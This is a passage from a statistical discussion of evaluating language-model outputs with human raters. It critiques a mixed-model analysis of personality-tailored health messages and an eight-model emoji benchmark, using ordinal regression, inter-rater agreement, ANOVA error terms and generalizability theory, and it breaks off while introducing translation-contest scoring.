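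P(rating ≤ *k*) = *F*(*τ*ₖ − *η*), where *F*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *η* is the sum of the predictors' effects, measured in *logits*, or units of log-odds. A higher *η* makes high ratings more likely. With thresholds at −2, −1.2, −0.4, 0.4, 1.2 and 2, the ratings are distributed as follows.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *η* = 0 | 12% | 11% | 17% | 20% | 17% | 11% | 12% | 4.0 |
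| *η* = 1 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 16% | 20% | 18% | 27% | 5.0 |

One extra logit multiplies the odds of exceeding any given rating by 2.7.

The equation for *η* has no intercept. Adding the same constant to *η* and to all six thresholds leaves every difference *τ*ₖ − *η* unchanged, so no amount of data could separate an intercept from the general level of the thresholds. The thresholds take the intercept's place, as a tutorial quoted in the Stan forum thread *Brms ordinal regression vs ordered_logistic/ordered_probit* also notes.

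The noise on the opinion scale has a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. The ICC is therefore the rater variance divided by the sum of the rater variance and 3.29.

### The regression and its results

Let *x* be 1 for a message from a system that knew the traits and 0 otherwise, and let *x̄* be the rater's person mean. In the notation used so far, the regression is

*η* = between effect × *x̄* + within effect × (*x* − *x̄*) + *u* + *s* × (*x* − *x̄*) + other predictors

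As before, *u* and *s* are the rater's random intercept and random slope. The other predictors include the rater's Big Five scores, health, current activity and exercise plans. For the empathy score, Hofer and colleagues used a beta regression, which suits continuous scores between two limits.

The table orders the results by average rating. The standard errors are posterior standard deviations, their Bayesian counterpart.

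| Question | Average rating | Within effect | Between effect | Standard error of between effect | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scared | 1.25 | −0.018 | −16.22 | 4.84 | 0.81 |
| Sad | 1.36 | 0.060 | −10.68 | 2.73 | 0.67 |
| Angry | 1.53 | −0.037 | −8.02 | 2.16 | 0.63 |
| Frustrated | 1.70 | 0.010 | −6.62 | 1.87 | 0.53 |
| Annoyed | 1.84 | −0.069 | −4.26 | 2.15 | 0.57 |
| Surprised | 2.39 | −0.050 | −2.17 | 1.53 | 0.60 |
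| Doesn't fit | 2.40 | 0.014 | −4.11 | 1.56 | 0.60 |
| Generic | 2.52 | 0.018 | −8.28 | 2.00 | 0.64 |
| Happy | 4.05 | −0.014 | 2.99 | 1.46 | 0.55 |
| Effective | 4.72 | −0.014 | 4.09 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| Personal | 4.89 | −0.022 | 3.56 | 1.52 | 0.59 |
| Engaging | 4.90 | 0.013 | 3.24 | 1.50 | 0.56 |
| Relevant | 4.97 | 0.025 | 3.73 | 1.53 | 0.59 |
| Professional | 5.19 | −0.018 | 5.66 | 1.54 | 0.59 |
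| Appropriate content | 5.24 | −0.001 | 4.90 | 1.48 | 0.55 |
| Appropriate to send | 5.26 | −0.010 | 4.63 | 1.47 | 0.54 |
| Empathy (0–100) | 60.09 | −0.023 | 0.85 | 3.36 | 0.23 |

The interval for every within effect includes zero. Hofer and colleagues count 14 between effects whose intervals exclude zero, which is all of them except those for empathy, happiness and surprise. Raters who saw a larger share of tailored messages found the messages more personal and more professional, and reported less fear and anger.

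The count is slightly uncertain. The lower limit for happiness is −0.34 in the paper's text and +0.34 in its table. Only +0.34 fits the standard error, and it would make the count 15. Hofer and colleagues also call their intervals 97% intervals, but they label the limits 3% and 97%. Capretto, Piho and colleagues (2022) explain in *Bambi* that those labels mark a 94% interval. A true 97% interval for annoyance would probably include zero.

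### How precise the within result is

The within and between effects appear to be in different units. Hofer and colleagues write that they left the person mean unstandardised, but they probably standardised the deviation from it. The between effect compares a rater who saw only tailored messages with one who saw none. The within effect should compare a tailored message with an untailored one, but its standard errors are too small for that. A centred 0/1 variable split almost evenly has a standard deviation of 0.5. In a cumulative logit model with 2,343 ratings, the standard error of its coefficient can't be below about √3 / (0.5 × √2343) = 0.07. The paper's standard errors for most questions are about 0.04, which is what a variable with a standard deviation of 1 would give.

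If so, doubling the coefficients gives the difference between a tailored and an untailored message. For "personal", the difference is −0.04 logits (interval −0.18 to 0.10). One logit on that question equals roughly 0.6 rating points, so the interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.06 points. This is strong evidence that personality information made little difference to how personal a message seemed, at least on average over the four ways of producing it.

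A simple comparison of all tailored with all untailored messages would have given almost the same answer. Only 0.03²/0.25 = 0.4% of the variance in *x* lies between raters, so the between effect has almost no weight in the pooled difference. Because the simple comparison was hardly biased, including the person mean corrected very little, and it added a second set of coefficients to interpret.

### Exposure as an explanation

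Hofer and colleagues take the pattern to suggest that tailoring works gradually. People may not notice that a particular message suits them, but may come to like a system whose messages consistently do. The researchers link this to Communication Accommodation Theory, which holds that people respond well to others who adapt to their way of speaking, but they applied the theory only after seeing the results. If they are right, developers should care more about tailoring consistently than about perfecting each message, and evaluators should measure how a person's relationship with a system develops.

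Hofer and colleagues qualify this conclusion because the study did not randomise exposure, the shares covered a narrow range, and each rater judged hypothetical messages in a single session. They also point out that a share does not capture the number, order or timing of messages. They list other explanations, including general first impressions and the possibility that some people are more receptive to tailored content, and recommend field studies that randomise exposure.

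Accumulation is also hard to infer from a rater's person mean, which covers the whole session, because the regression then uses messages the rater has not yet seen to predict the rating of the first one. Accumulated exposure should change a rater's ratings as the session goes on. The share of tailored messages among those seen *so far* would be a more direct predictor, and it would vary within raters.

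To check for confounding, Hofer and colleagues correlated exposure with the raters' traits and circumstances. All the correlations were below 0.15, which they found reassuring. The appendix gives a p-value of 0.000 for a correlation of 0.12 with agreeableness, but this was calculated as if each rater's repeated rows came from different people. With a sample size of 90, the number of raters, the p-value would be about 0.26. The correlations are therefore compatible with chance, but they cover only the traits the study measured, and a very small correlation with an unmeasured trait would be enough to produce the reported effects.

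### What a high ICC does not show

For 16 of the 17 questions, more than half of the variance lay between raters. Hofer and colleagues take this as a sign that perceptions of the messages are stable and shaped by exposure. The ICC supports the claim about stability but not the one about exposure, because raters' baselines can differ for any reason. If every rater had seen 48% tailored messages, exposure could not have explained any difference between them, but the ICC could still have been 0.59.

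By the paper's own coefficients, exposure would explain very little of the difference between raters, so nearly all of it must come from something else, such as severity. For "personal", an ICC of 0.59 implies a rater variance of 3.29 × 0.59/0.41 = 4.73. With a between effect of 3.56 and a standard deviation of 0.03, exposure contributes (3.56 × 0.03)² = 0.011 to this variance, or about 0.2%. Even for "scared", which has the largest coefficient, the share is under 2%.

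A high ICC also makes a between-rater effect harder to estimate. When raters differ more for other reasons, a few lenient raters who saw slightly more tailored messages can more easily create an apparent effect.

### Standard errors that are too small

The following check uses the paper's published figures to assess how precisely 90 raters could measure a between effect on "personal". The paper's own analysis does not include this check.

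1. The rater variance of 4.73 gives a standard deviation of 2.175 logits.
2. Suppose the data revealed each rater's baseline perfectly. Estimating the between effect would then be an ordinary regression of 90 baselines on 90 person means.
3. The standard error of that slope is the standard deviation of the baselines, divided by the standard deviation of the person means and by the square root of the number of raters. This is 2.175 / (0.03 × √90) = 7.6.

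The paper reports 1.52, a fifth of 7.6. The true value should be a little above 7.6, because a rater's baseline can't be estimated perfectly from about 26 ratings. To reach 1.52 with the same spread in exposure, the study would have needed about 2,300 raters.

Rounding of the 0.03 figure can't explain the gap. Even if half the raters had seen 40% tailored messages and the other half 57%, the widest spread the reported range allows, the standard error would be 2.7. The prior on the coefficient is unlikely to explain it either. According to Capretto and colleagues, Bambi's default prior for a coefficient in such a model has a standard deviation of 2.5 divided by the predictor's standard deviation. For exposure this is 2.5/0.03 = 83, far too wide to make the estimate precise.

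A coefficient of 3.56 with a standard error of 7.6 would be far from statistically significant. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.05 between exposure and the raters' baselines. In samples of 90 people with no true relationship, correlations vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

The empathy score is a useful comparison because beta regression has an ordinary intercept. If Hofer and colleagues calculated its ICC of 0.23 with the same noise variance of 3.29, the standard deviation between raters is 0.98 logits. The formula then gives a standard error of 3.4 for the between effect, close to the reported 3.36. So the calculation works for the only outcome fitted without thresholds, and that outcome shows no between effect. Measured in logits, raters also differed less on empathy than on "personal", so the between effect should have been more precise for empathy, but its standard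 error is more than twice the one for "personal".

The low ICC for empathy may come from the calculation, which uses the logit model's noise variance of 3.29. That value does not describe the noise in a beta regression. Hofer and colleagues suggest instead that empathy depends more on the particular message, or that a 100-point scale allows finer distinctions. But a rater standard deviation of 0.98 logits would give raters' average scores a standard deviation of about 20 points, compared with 24.7 for all the empathy scores together. That would put roughly 60% of the variance between raters, much as for the other questions.

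The raw averages don't give the between effects much support either. Hofer and colleagues compared raters with the lowest exposure (40–44%) and the highest (52.5–57%). Positive ratings were 5–10% higher in the high-exposure group, or up to about half a point. Even with 22 raters in each group, the difference between the group averages would have a standard error of about 0.4 points. The groups were probably much smaller, because the cut-offs divide the range of exposure into four equal intervals, and exposure has a standard deviation of 0.03, so few raters would fall in the outer two.

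For negative emotions, the averages sometimes moved opposite to the model's predictions. Hofer and colleagues attribute this to a floor effect, since over 70% of raters gave these emotions the lowest score, and they advise caution about these results. A floor effect makes a decrease hard to see, but it doesn't by itself turn a decrease into an increase. For "scared", the coefficient implies that raising the share of tailored messages from 40% to 57% divides the odds of a higher rating by about 16.

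### Exposure as a substitute for the intercept

The between effects closely follow the average ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across the 16 questions with seven-point scales. The coefficients range from −16.2 for "scared" (average rating 1.25) to +5.7 for "professional" (average rating 5.19).

The exposure explanation also predicts the signs, because the desirable qualities all have high averages and the unpleasant reactions have low ones. But it doesn't obviously explain why the effect is strongest for fear, the reaction that raters reported least. A simpler explanation is available, though it remains an inference until someone refits the model.

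Bayesian models need a prior for each threshold. For seven categories, Bambi's documented default priors have means of −2, −1.2, −0.4, 0.4, 1.2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. These means are the thresholds in the example above, and at *η* = 0 they imply an average rating of 4. To fit the actual average of 5.19, either all six thresholds must shift down or *η* must shift up.

Without an intercept, only a predictor that is nearly the same for all raters can raise every rater's *η* by about the same amount. Exposure can do this because it hardly varies from its average of about 0.484. A coefficient of 5.66 therefore adds about 5.66 × 0.484 = 2.7 logits to every rater's *η*.

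Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that exposure has no effect and the "professional" ratings call for thresholds 2.7 logits below the default means. The model has two ways to describe them:

- **Move the thresholds.** Each of the six then lies 2.7 standard deviations from its prior mean. Together, the priors make this several billion times less probable than leaving the thresholds where they are.
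- **Use exposure.** The thresholds stay in place and exposure gets a coefficient of 5.66. With a prior standard deviation of 83, this costs almost nothing.

The second description also predicts that raters with more tailored messages will give higher ratings. The data can test this only weakly, because one standard deviation of exposure changes the prediction by only 0.17 logits, while raters' baselines vary by about 2.2 logits. The priors therefore largely determine the coefficient.

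The same reasoning explains most of the unexpected precision. An average of six thresholds with prior standard deviations of 1 has a standard deviation of 0.41. Combining this with the uncertainty about the average rater, 2.175/√90 = 0.23, and dividing by 0.484 gives a standard error of about 1.0. The paper's 1.5 is much closer to this than to 7.6, and the other predictors in the regression could explain some of the remaining uncertainty.

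The health-message study has more than 2,000 ratings, which would usually outweigh such priors. In Bambi's guide, a model fitted to 9,930 judgements of moral dilemmas produces thresholds almost identical to those calculated directly from the data. The lowest is −1.917 in the model and −1.916 in the direct calculation. But that model, unlike the health-message one, has no predictor that can stand in for the intercept. In the health-message study, more ratings from the same people would make the estimated difference between the thresholds and *η* more precise, but would not show which of the two had moved.

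Collinearity checks don't detect whether a predictor is nearly constant. Hofer and colleagues report variance inflation factors below 2 for both exposure terms, but these factors only measure how strongly the predictors are related to one another.

Hofer and colleagues report no priors, so they most likely used Bambi's defaults. Their formula also lacks the "0 +" that Bambi's guide uses to leave out the intercept, but Bambi's source code imports functions named "check_ordinal_formula" and "remove_common_intercept", which suggests that the package removes it anyway. This also affects the predictors, which Bambi centres when a model has an intercept, according to Capretto and colleagues. Bambi presumably centred exposure automatically in the empathy regression, but probably not in the other 16.

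Subtracting 0.484 from every person mean and refitting the model would show whether this explanation is correct, because exposure would then average about zero and could no longer raise or lower everybody's ratings. If it is correct, the standard errors will rise to around 7 or 8 for most questions and the link with average ratings will disappear. Wider priors for the thresholds should have a similar effect.

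Hofer and colleagues may already have fitted something close to this. They tried standardising exposure, which normally includes centring it, but the effective number of posterior samples fell by 40%, so they kept the unstandardised version, which ran more stably. Sampling would be expected to become less efficient if the thresholds had to move far from their priors because exposure could no longer shift the predicted ratings in their place. The coefficients from the standardised version would be more informative about exposure than the published ones.

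### A difference between systems in the appendix

Centring also affects the study's comparison of the four ways of producing messages. Hofer and colleagues report no credible differences between them and conclude that simple prompting did as well as fine-tuning or retrieval. The regressions in their appendix include an interaction between the method and the rater's exposure, which is again uncentred. The coefficient for "fine-tuned" therefore compares fine-tuning with the basic prompt for a rater who saw no tailored messages. At least 40% of the messages each rater saw were tailored, so the coefficient is an extrapolation and its interval is wide. In the regression for "personal", it is −2.01, with an interval from −5.22 to 1.33.

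The comparison for a typical rater is the method's coefficient plus 0.484 times its interaction with exposure. For "personal" this gives −2.006 + 0.484 × 0.967 = −1.54. The table shows the same calculation for several questions, in logits relative to the basic prompt.

| Question | Few-shot | Fine-tuned | RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | −0.03 | −1.54 | 0.02 |
| Relevant | −0.10 | −1.27 | 0.01 |
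| Generic | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Doesn't fit | 0.15 | 1.01 | 0.08 |
| Engaging | −0.25 | −1.45 | −0.01 |
| Effective | −0.22 | −1.28 | −0.04 |
| Professional | −0.15 | −1.18 | 0.01 |

RAG performed almost the same as the basic prompt, and few-shot prompting was close to it. The fine-tuned systems did worse on every question in the table, by nearly one rating point on "personal". The appendix gives no standard errors for these sums, but judging by those of the other coefficients, they are probably between 0.1 and 0.2 logits, so the fine-tuned results are unlikely to be due to chance.

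Every rater could receive messages from all four methods, so this comparison relies mainly on differences within raters, and a problem with the between effect of exposure should hardly affect it. A greater concern is that the fine-tuned systems withheld many more messages than the basic prompt did, so raters judged the two on different mixes of situations. Comparing them only on situations where both sent a message would show how much of the gap remains.

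The fine-tuned systems are also the only ones in which personality information seems to have changed the ratings of individual messages. For empathy, the appendix reports an interaction of −0.208 between fine-tuning and the within effect, with an interval from −0.314 to −0.099. If the deviation was standardised, tailored messages from the fine-tuned system scored about 0.4 logits below its untailored ones, or roughly ten points out of 100. This is one of 51 such interactions across the 17 outcomes, but it is more than three and a half standard errors from zero, so it is worth testing in new data.

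## Eight systems and three raters: an emoji benchmark

A fully crossed evaluation, unlike the health-message study, does not need centring, but its raters can still disagree about which system is better. In one benchmark of emoji summaries, they disagreed so much that the ranking of the systems could not be trusted.

Fardeen Sadab and Adib Sakhawat asked eight language models to express the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis, and ranked the models by how highly people rated the results. In September 2026 they published an audit of their benchmark, *Two Emojis of Difference*, and withdrew the ranking. Three Bangla speakers had each scored all eight systems on the same 290 sentences, rating from 1 to 5 how well the emojis captured the emotion.

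| System | Average rating | Emojis per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.667 | 4.95 |
| Mistral-Large | 3.638 | 4.87 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 3.579 | 4.92 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 3.516 | 4.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.454 | 3.45 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 3.443 | 2.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 3.421 | 3.88 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 3.325 | 2.58 |

### Correlation and agreement

The three raters' averages were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, so the raters differed far more than the systems did. The correlations between pairs of raters were 0.17, 0.18 and 0.17, which Sadab and Sakhawat at first reported as low but positive agreement.

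A Pearson correlation measures how closely two raters' scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It doesn't change if one rater adds two points to every score. In the invented ratings that introduced the rating equation, Mara gave four outputs 2, 3, 3 and 4, and Owen gave them 4, 5, 5 and 6. Their correlation is 1, although they never gave an output the same score.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is a coefficient that does count such differences:

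alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

In the version for numerical scores, observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same output. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two scores drawn from the whole pool. Alpha is 1 if raters always give identical scores, and 0 if their scores for the same output are no closer than scores drawn at random. For Mara and Owen the observed value is 4 and the expected value is 3.43, so alpha is −0.17.

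For the emoji ratings, the version of alpha for ordered categories was 0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.039. One pair of raters had a correlation of 0.17 but an alpha of −0.11, which is slightly worse than chance.

Differences in rater severity explain most of the gap between the two measures. The single-rater agreement ICC, the share of variance between outputs, was 0.116. Severity accounted for about 29% of the variance, and excluding it raises the between-output share to 0.116/0.71 = 0.16, which is close to the correlations. Alpha is lower than 0.116 because the panel is small. Two scores for the same output always come from different raters, but about a third of the pairs drawn from the pooled scores come from the same rater and share that rater's severity. This reduces the expected disagreement, which lowers alpha.

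In *Agreement is overrated*, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) recommend reporting correlation alongside agreement. They argue that people can hold different but equally valid opinions of a text, and that a strict judge can still be consistent with a lenient one. They examined 135 papers on text generation and found that only 24 reported any measure of agreement. The usual thresholds would rule out most of those evaluations.

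They are right about severity when every rater scores every system, because three raters of very unequal severity could then rank the systems identically and still have an alpha near zero. But the raters' average scores for the eight systems are more relevant to a ranking than a correlation across all 2,320 outputs, which also reflects agreement about which sentences are easy to express in emojis. Kendall's rank correlations between the raters' averages were −0.36, 0.07 and 0.00, so the raters had no common order of preference.

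### The analysis of variance, step by step

An *analysis of variance* compares the spread of the systems' averages with the spread that other sources of variation would produce. It expresses each spread as a *mean square*, on the scale of a single rating.

1. Each system's average rests on 870 ratings (290 sentences × 3 raters). The eight averages have a variance of 0.0136, and multiplying this by 870 gives a system mean square of 11.85.
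2. Each rater also has an average for each system, 24 averages in all. Subtracting the rater's severity and the system's overall standing from each one leaves that rater's particular liking for that system. These leftovers have a variance of 0.070, with 14 degrees of freedom. Multiplying by 290 gives a rater-by-system mean square of 20.25.
3. Part of each rating remains after the analyst has removed the effects of system, rater, sentence and every pairing of the three. The mean square of these remainders, the *residual*, is 0.64.

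The *F* statistic is the system mean square divided by another mean square, called the *error term*. With the residual as the error term, *F* is 18.62 (*p* < 10⁻¹⁶). With the rater-by-system interaction instead, *F* is 0.59 (*p* = 0.76).

The two results differ so much because of what each mean square contains. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, gives the general formulas. For this design they are:

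expected system mean square = σ²(*e*) + 290 σ²(*RS*) + 3 σ²(*SI*) + 870 σ²(*S*)

expected rater-by-system mean square = σ²(*e*) + 290 σ²(*RS*)

expected residual mean square = σ²(*e*)

Here σ² is the variance of a term in the rating equation, and *SI* is the system-by-item interaction, which the shorter equation left inside *e*. The system mean square includes σ²(*RS*) because a system's average partly reflects how much these three raters happened to like it. Dividing by the residual does not remove that contribution. Even if the systems had equal averages across raters in general, the expected system mean square would be about 20.5 and *F* would be about 32, which is larger than the "highly significant" 18.62.

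*Fixed or random?* (Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler, 2022) measured how often a similar mistake produces false positives, using simulated heights of plants on two to eight mountains. Temperature had no effect on average, but its effect varied from mountain to mountain, much as a preference for one system varies from rater to rater. Analyses that left out the mountains found a significant effect of temperature about 20% of the time when this variation was small and 80% when it was larger, instead of the intended 5%.

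### Which raters and sentences a test covers

Each error term corresponds to a different claim about what would happen if someone repeated the evaluation. The table adds two tests that Sadab and Sakhawat did not report.

| In a repeat of the study | Error mean square | *F* |
|---|---|---|
| Same raters, same sentences | 0.64 | 18.6 |
| Same raters, new sentences | 0.91 | 13 |
| New raters, same sentences | 20.25 | 0.59 |
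| New raters, new sentences | 20.5 | 0.58 |

The 0.91 is calculated from the paper's variance shares. Severity, sentences, the rater-by-item interaction and the residual make up 91.9% of the variance, and the rater-by-system interaction makes up another 3.5%. That leaves about 4.6%, or 0.09, for the system-by-item interaction. The total is then 0.64 + 3 × 0.09 = 0.91.

Sadab and Sakhawat equate the first test with the common practice of averaging the raters' scores and running a paired test over sentences. Strictly, that practice corresponds to the second row, where the *F* of about 13 would still be very strong evidence that these three raters, as a panel, prefer some systems to others.

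Making such a claim means treating the three raters as fixed, which is legitimate when only their opinions count. It might be enough for a publisher choosing a tool for its three staff editors. Sadab and Sakhawat wanted to rank systems for Bangla speakers in general, so they needed the test against the rater-by-system interaction.

Researchers in other fields have made the same mistake with things other than raters. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) describes a thought experiment Clark used in 1973 to explain what he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Two experimenters want to know whether people perform a task better on nouns than on verbs. Each tests a different random sample of words, then makes a claim about all nouns and verbs, although the analysis covers only the words sampled.

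Large interactions also occur when language models do the rating. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) compared several ways of prompting such judges. The choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variance in scores, the prompting strategy for 1.2%, and the interaction between them for 5.6%. Part of that interaction came from one judge that gave unusually low scores under the simplest prompt. Still, a general claim that one strategy produces higher scores would depend heavily on which judges the researchers picked.

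### Pairs of systems and panels of two

The eight systems form 28 pairs. A paired test over sentences found a significant difference in 19 of them, or 13 after correcting for multiple testing. A test with the rater as the unit of replication found no significant differences.

All three raters agreed on which system was better for only five pairs of systems. If each rater had ordered the systems at random, they would have agreed on about seven pairs, since three coin tosses all match a quarter of the time.

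Sadab and Sakhawat also recalculated the ranking with each rater left out in turn.

| Panel | Top system | Rank of Claude-3-Haiku | Correlation with the full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three raters | Gemma-3-27B | 3 | – |
| Without rater 1 | Claude-3-Haiku | 1 | 0.55 |
| Without rater 2 | Gemma-3-27B | 4 | 0.90 |
| Without rater 3 | Mistral-Large | 8 | 0.62 |

The paper's abstract states that removing any rater changes the winner, but in the results the winner changes in two of the three cases. A change of winner is weak evidence on its own, because Gemma and Mistral differ by only 0.03 points, less than the standard error of about 0.05 that comes from the choice of sentences alone. Claude-3-Haiku's move from first place to last is much stronger evidence. Rater severity can't explain it, because dropping a severe rater raises every system's average by the same amount.

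The leave-one-rater-out check is easy to run and explain, but it can't show how a new rater would rank the systems. A stable ranking across the three panels would be only modest reassurance, since any two panels share a rater.

### A taste for longer answers

Much of the disagreement between raters was about length. Across the eight systems, average emoji count had a rank correlation of 0.90 with average rating, and length accounted for 78.7% of the variance between the systems' averages. In a mixed model with random effects for sentences and raters, each additional emoji added 0.159 points to the rating. The gap between first and last place was 0.341 points, about the effect of two additional emojis.

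That average combines three quite different slopes. One rater's scores rose by 0.085 points per emoji and another's by 0.329, while the third's fell by 0.024, which was not statistically significant. Gemma used 2.37 more emojis per answer than Grok. At these rates, the extra emojis would raise Gemma's score relative to Grok's by 0.20 points with the first rater and 0.78 with the second, and lower it by 0.06 with the third. If the same slopes apply to the systems' averages, differences between the raters' slopes produce nearly half of the rater-by-system variance (0.032 of 0.068).

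This doesn't necessarily make length a bias, because the raters were scoring how well the emojis captured an emotion, and five emojis may sometimes do that better than two. To separate length from other qualities, Sadab and Sakhawat compared two systems only when they had used the same number of emojis for the same sentence, which left 2,599 comparisons. Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from sixth place to first, winning 60% of its comparisons, and Grok-4-Fast rose from last to fourth.

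The new order has a correlation of 0.12 with the old one, so the two are essentially unrelated, although the paper describes the change as a reversal. The matched comparisons remove differences in length but still depend on the same three raters. The interval around Gemini's win rate (54% to 66%) accounts for uncertainty from the choice of sentences but not from the choice of raters, so a different panel might well have put another system first at equal length too.

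### Generalizability theory

The analysis of variance tests whether the systems differ. *Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in the 1960s for educational tests, also estimates how reliable a ranking is and how that reliability would change with more raters or items.

The theory distinguishes the *object of measurement* from the *facets*, the conditions that could have been different. In an essay exam, the students are the object of measurement, and the essay topics and examiners are the facets. In the emoji benchmark, the systems are the object of measurement, and the sentences and raters are the facets. A *G study* estimates the variance of each term, and a *D study* (for "decision") uses those variances to predict the reliability of other designs.

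The *generalizability coefficient*, *G*, is the share of the variance in the systems' averages that reflects real differences between systems:

*G* = σ²(*S*) / (σ²(*S*) + σ²(*RS*)/*n*ᵣ + σ²(*SI*)/*n*ᵢ + σ²(*e*)/(*n*ᵣ*n*ᵢ))

Here *n*ᵣ is the number of raters and *n*ᵢ is the number of items. Severity does not appear because it cancels in a crossed design. A *G* of 1 means that a new panel and new sentences would produce the same differences between systems. Evaluators conventionally aim for at least 0.8.

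From the mean squares, the rater-by-system variance is (20.25 − 0.64)/290 = 0.068. The error in a system's average is then:

- 0.068/3 = 0.0225 from the rater-by-system interaction
- 0.09/290 = 0.0003 from the system-by-item interaction
- 0.64/870 = 0.0007 from the residual

Disagreement between raters accounts for 96% of the total of 0.0236. The formula for *G* divides this part only by the number of raters, so adding sentences can't reduce it. Sadab and Sakhawat report a *G* of 0.336 and conclude that three raters could not reach 0.8 even with 500,000 sentences. On their figures, infinitely many sentences would raise *G* only to 0.346.

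Brennan shows the same limit in an invented writing exam with three essay topics and two examiners, where *G* is 0.74. An older formula that treats all error as one quantity predicts that doubling the number of topics would raise *G* to 0.85. The correct figure is 0.82, because adding topics does not change the examiners' disagreement about the students.

The limit is more severe for some tasks than for others. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) analysed three experts' ratings of 16 summarisation systems and found that the rater-by-system variance was 0.34 times the system variance. At that ratio, three raters and enough articles would give a *G* of about 0.90. In the emoji benchmark the ratio is 5.7, even with the system variance implied by Sadab and Sakhawat's *G*.

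Treating the three raters as fixed changes the answer greatly, because their shared preferences then count as real differences between systems. *G* is then about 1 − 1/13 = 0.92. The same choice mattered much less in Kishore's simulation.

### Where 0.336 and 27 raters come from

Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that 27 raters would bring *G* to 0.8 with the present 290 sentences. Both this figure and the 0.336 depend on σ²(*S*), the variance of the systems' true averages, and the paper does not state how it was estimated.

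The standard method solves the expected mean squares for σ²(*S*):

σ²(*S*) = (11.85 − 20.25 − 0.91 + 0.64)/870 = −0.010

In a crossed design, any *F* below 1 against the rater-by-system interaction gives a negative variance estimate. Analysts usually set such an estimate to zero because a variance can't be negative, and that would make *G* zero too. The reported *G* must therefore come from a different estimate.

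An error variance of 0.0236 and a *G* of 0.336 imply a system variance of 0.0119. This is exactly the variance of the eight published averages when the sum of squares is divided by eight. The same value reproduces the paper's figure of 27 raters for a *G* of 0.8 and comes within one rater of its 70 for 0.9, so it is almost certainly what Sadab and Sakhawat used.

The trouble is that the published averages vary partly because of the raters and the noise. Their variance estimates the true system variance *plus* the error, and the formula for *G* then adds the error a second time in the denominator. (Dividing by eight instead of seven matters much less. It is defensible if these eight systems are the only ones of interest, and dividing by seven would give a *G* of 0.37.)

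Even if all eight systems were equally good, error would make their averages vary, with an expected variance of 0.0236, or 0.0206 when dividing by eight. The paper's method would then typically give a *G* of about 0.0206/(0.0206 + 0.0236) = 0.47. The benchmark's *G* of 0.336 is lower than this.

The figure of 27 raters is therefore correct only if the true system variance happens to be 0.0119. The standard estimate of zero gives no answer, because no number of raters can produce a reliable ranking of equal systems. But that estimate is itself very uncertain. An approximate 95% interval can be calculated from the *F* distribution:

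1. The observed *F* is 0.585. With 7 and 14 degrees of freedom, the 2.5th percentile of the distribution is 0.217. The ratio of the two expected mean squares could therefore be as high as 0.585/0.217 = 2.7.
2. If the rater-by-system mean square is taken as 20.25, the system variance could be as high as (2.7 − 1) × 20.25/870, or about 0.039.
3. With a system variance of 0.039, eight raters would be enough for a *G* of 0.8.

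The data are thus compatible with needing eight raters, 27, or 1,000, or with no number being enough. The paper's main point still holds, because even at the top of this interval, *G* could not exceed 0.63 with three raters, however many sentences they rated.

Sadab and Sakhawat recommend running a small crossed pilot to work out how many raters an evaluation needs. Their own data show that this advice is limited when the pilot has only three raters, because the calculation needs the system variance as well as the disagreement between raters. Anand prefers to report the smallest difference an evaluation could detect, which does not depend on the system variance. For two emoji systems rated by the present panel, that difference is about 0.47 points, which is more than the gap between first and last place.

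### Why a non-significant result does not show a tie

The audit's test had only three raters, so its p-value of 0.76 is little evidence that the systems are equal. The test had low *power*, meaning a low chance of detecting a real difference. If the systems' true averages were spread as widely as the observed ones, with a standard deviation of 0.12 points, the test would reach significance only about 18% of the time. Power would reach 80% only if the standard deviation were about 0.31 points, almost as large as the observed gap between the best and worst systems.

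The tests on individual pairs had even less power. Because the three raters are the only replications, each comparison has two degrees of freedom, and a typical pair would need to differ by about 0.9 points to be significant. Unsurprisingly, none of the 28 pairs was significant. In their simulations, Oberpriller and colleagues likewise found that power depended more on the number of groups and the variation between them than on the total number of observations.

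A variance estimate of zero also doesn't show that the true variance is zero. SAS's *Negative Variance Component Estimates*, a guide for users of its statistical software, explains that noisy data can produce a negative estimate even when the true value is positive. Some fitting methods, including the maximum likelihood methods common in mixed-model software, report these cases as zero. If the emoji systems had a true variance of 0.0119, about 30% of three-person panels would give an *F* below 1.

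The estimate of how much raters disagree is also imprecise, and the power calculations depend on it. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.035 to 0.17, even assuming that a rater's liking for one system is independent of their liking for another. A rater who enjoys long answers will tend to favour several systems at once, so the real uncertainty is larger. Sadab and Sakhawat add that all three raters were university-educated and of similar age. They suggest that a broader panel might disagree less, but it could also disagree more.

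Gemma ranked first and Grok last, with an estimated difference of 0.34 points on a five-point scale. When generalized to raters beyond these three, that difference has a 95% interval from about −0.12 to 0.81, so Bangla speakers in general might slightly prefer Grok or might prefer Gemma by about 0.8 points.

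## Translation contests: scores standardised by rater

Translation contests are usually too large for every rater to score everything, as the three raters of the emoji benchmark did. WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation, ranks up to twenty or so systems for each language pair, and most raters see only a fraction of the output. For several years its organisers handled rater severity by standardising the scores. They subtracted the rater's mean from each score and divided by the rater's standard deviation. This removes severity, but when raters see different mixes of systems it also removes part of the difference between the systems.

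### Direct assessment

Until 2016, WMT's official results came from *relative ranking*, in which raters put five translations of the same passage in order. A system could lose ground because raters often compared it with a human translation, or gain because it often appeared beside weak competitors. In 2017 WMT switched to *direct assessment*, a method that Yvette Graham and colleagues had developed, in which raters score one translation at a time from 0 to 100. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, describes the change and the scoring formula:

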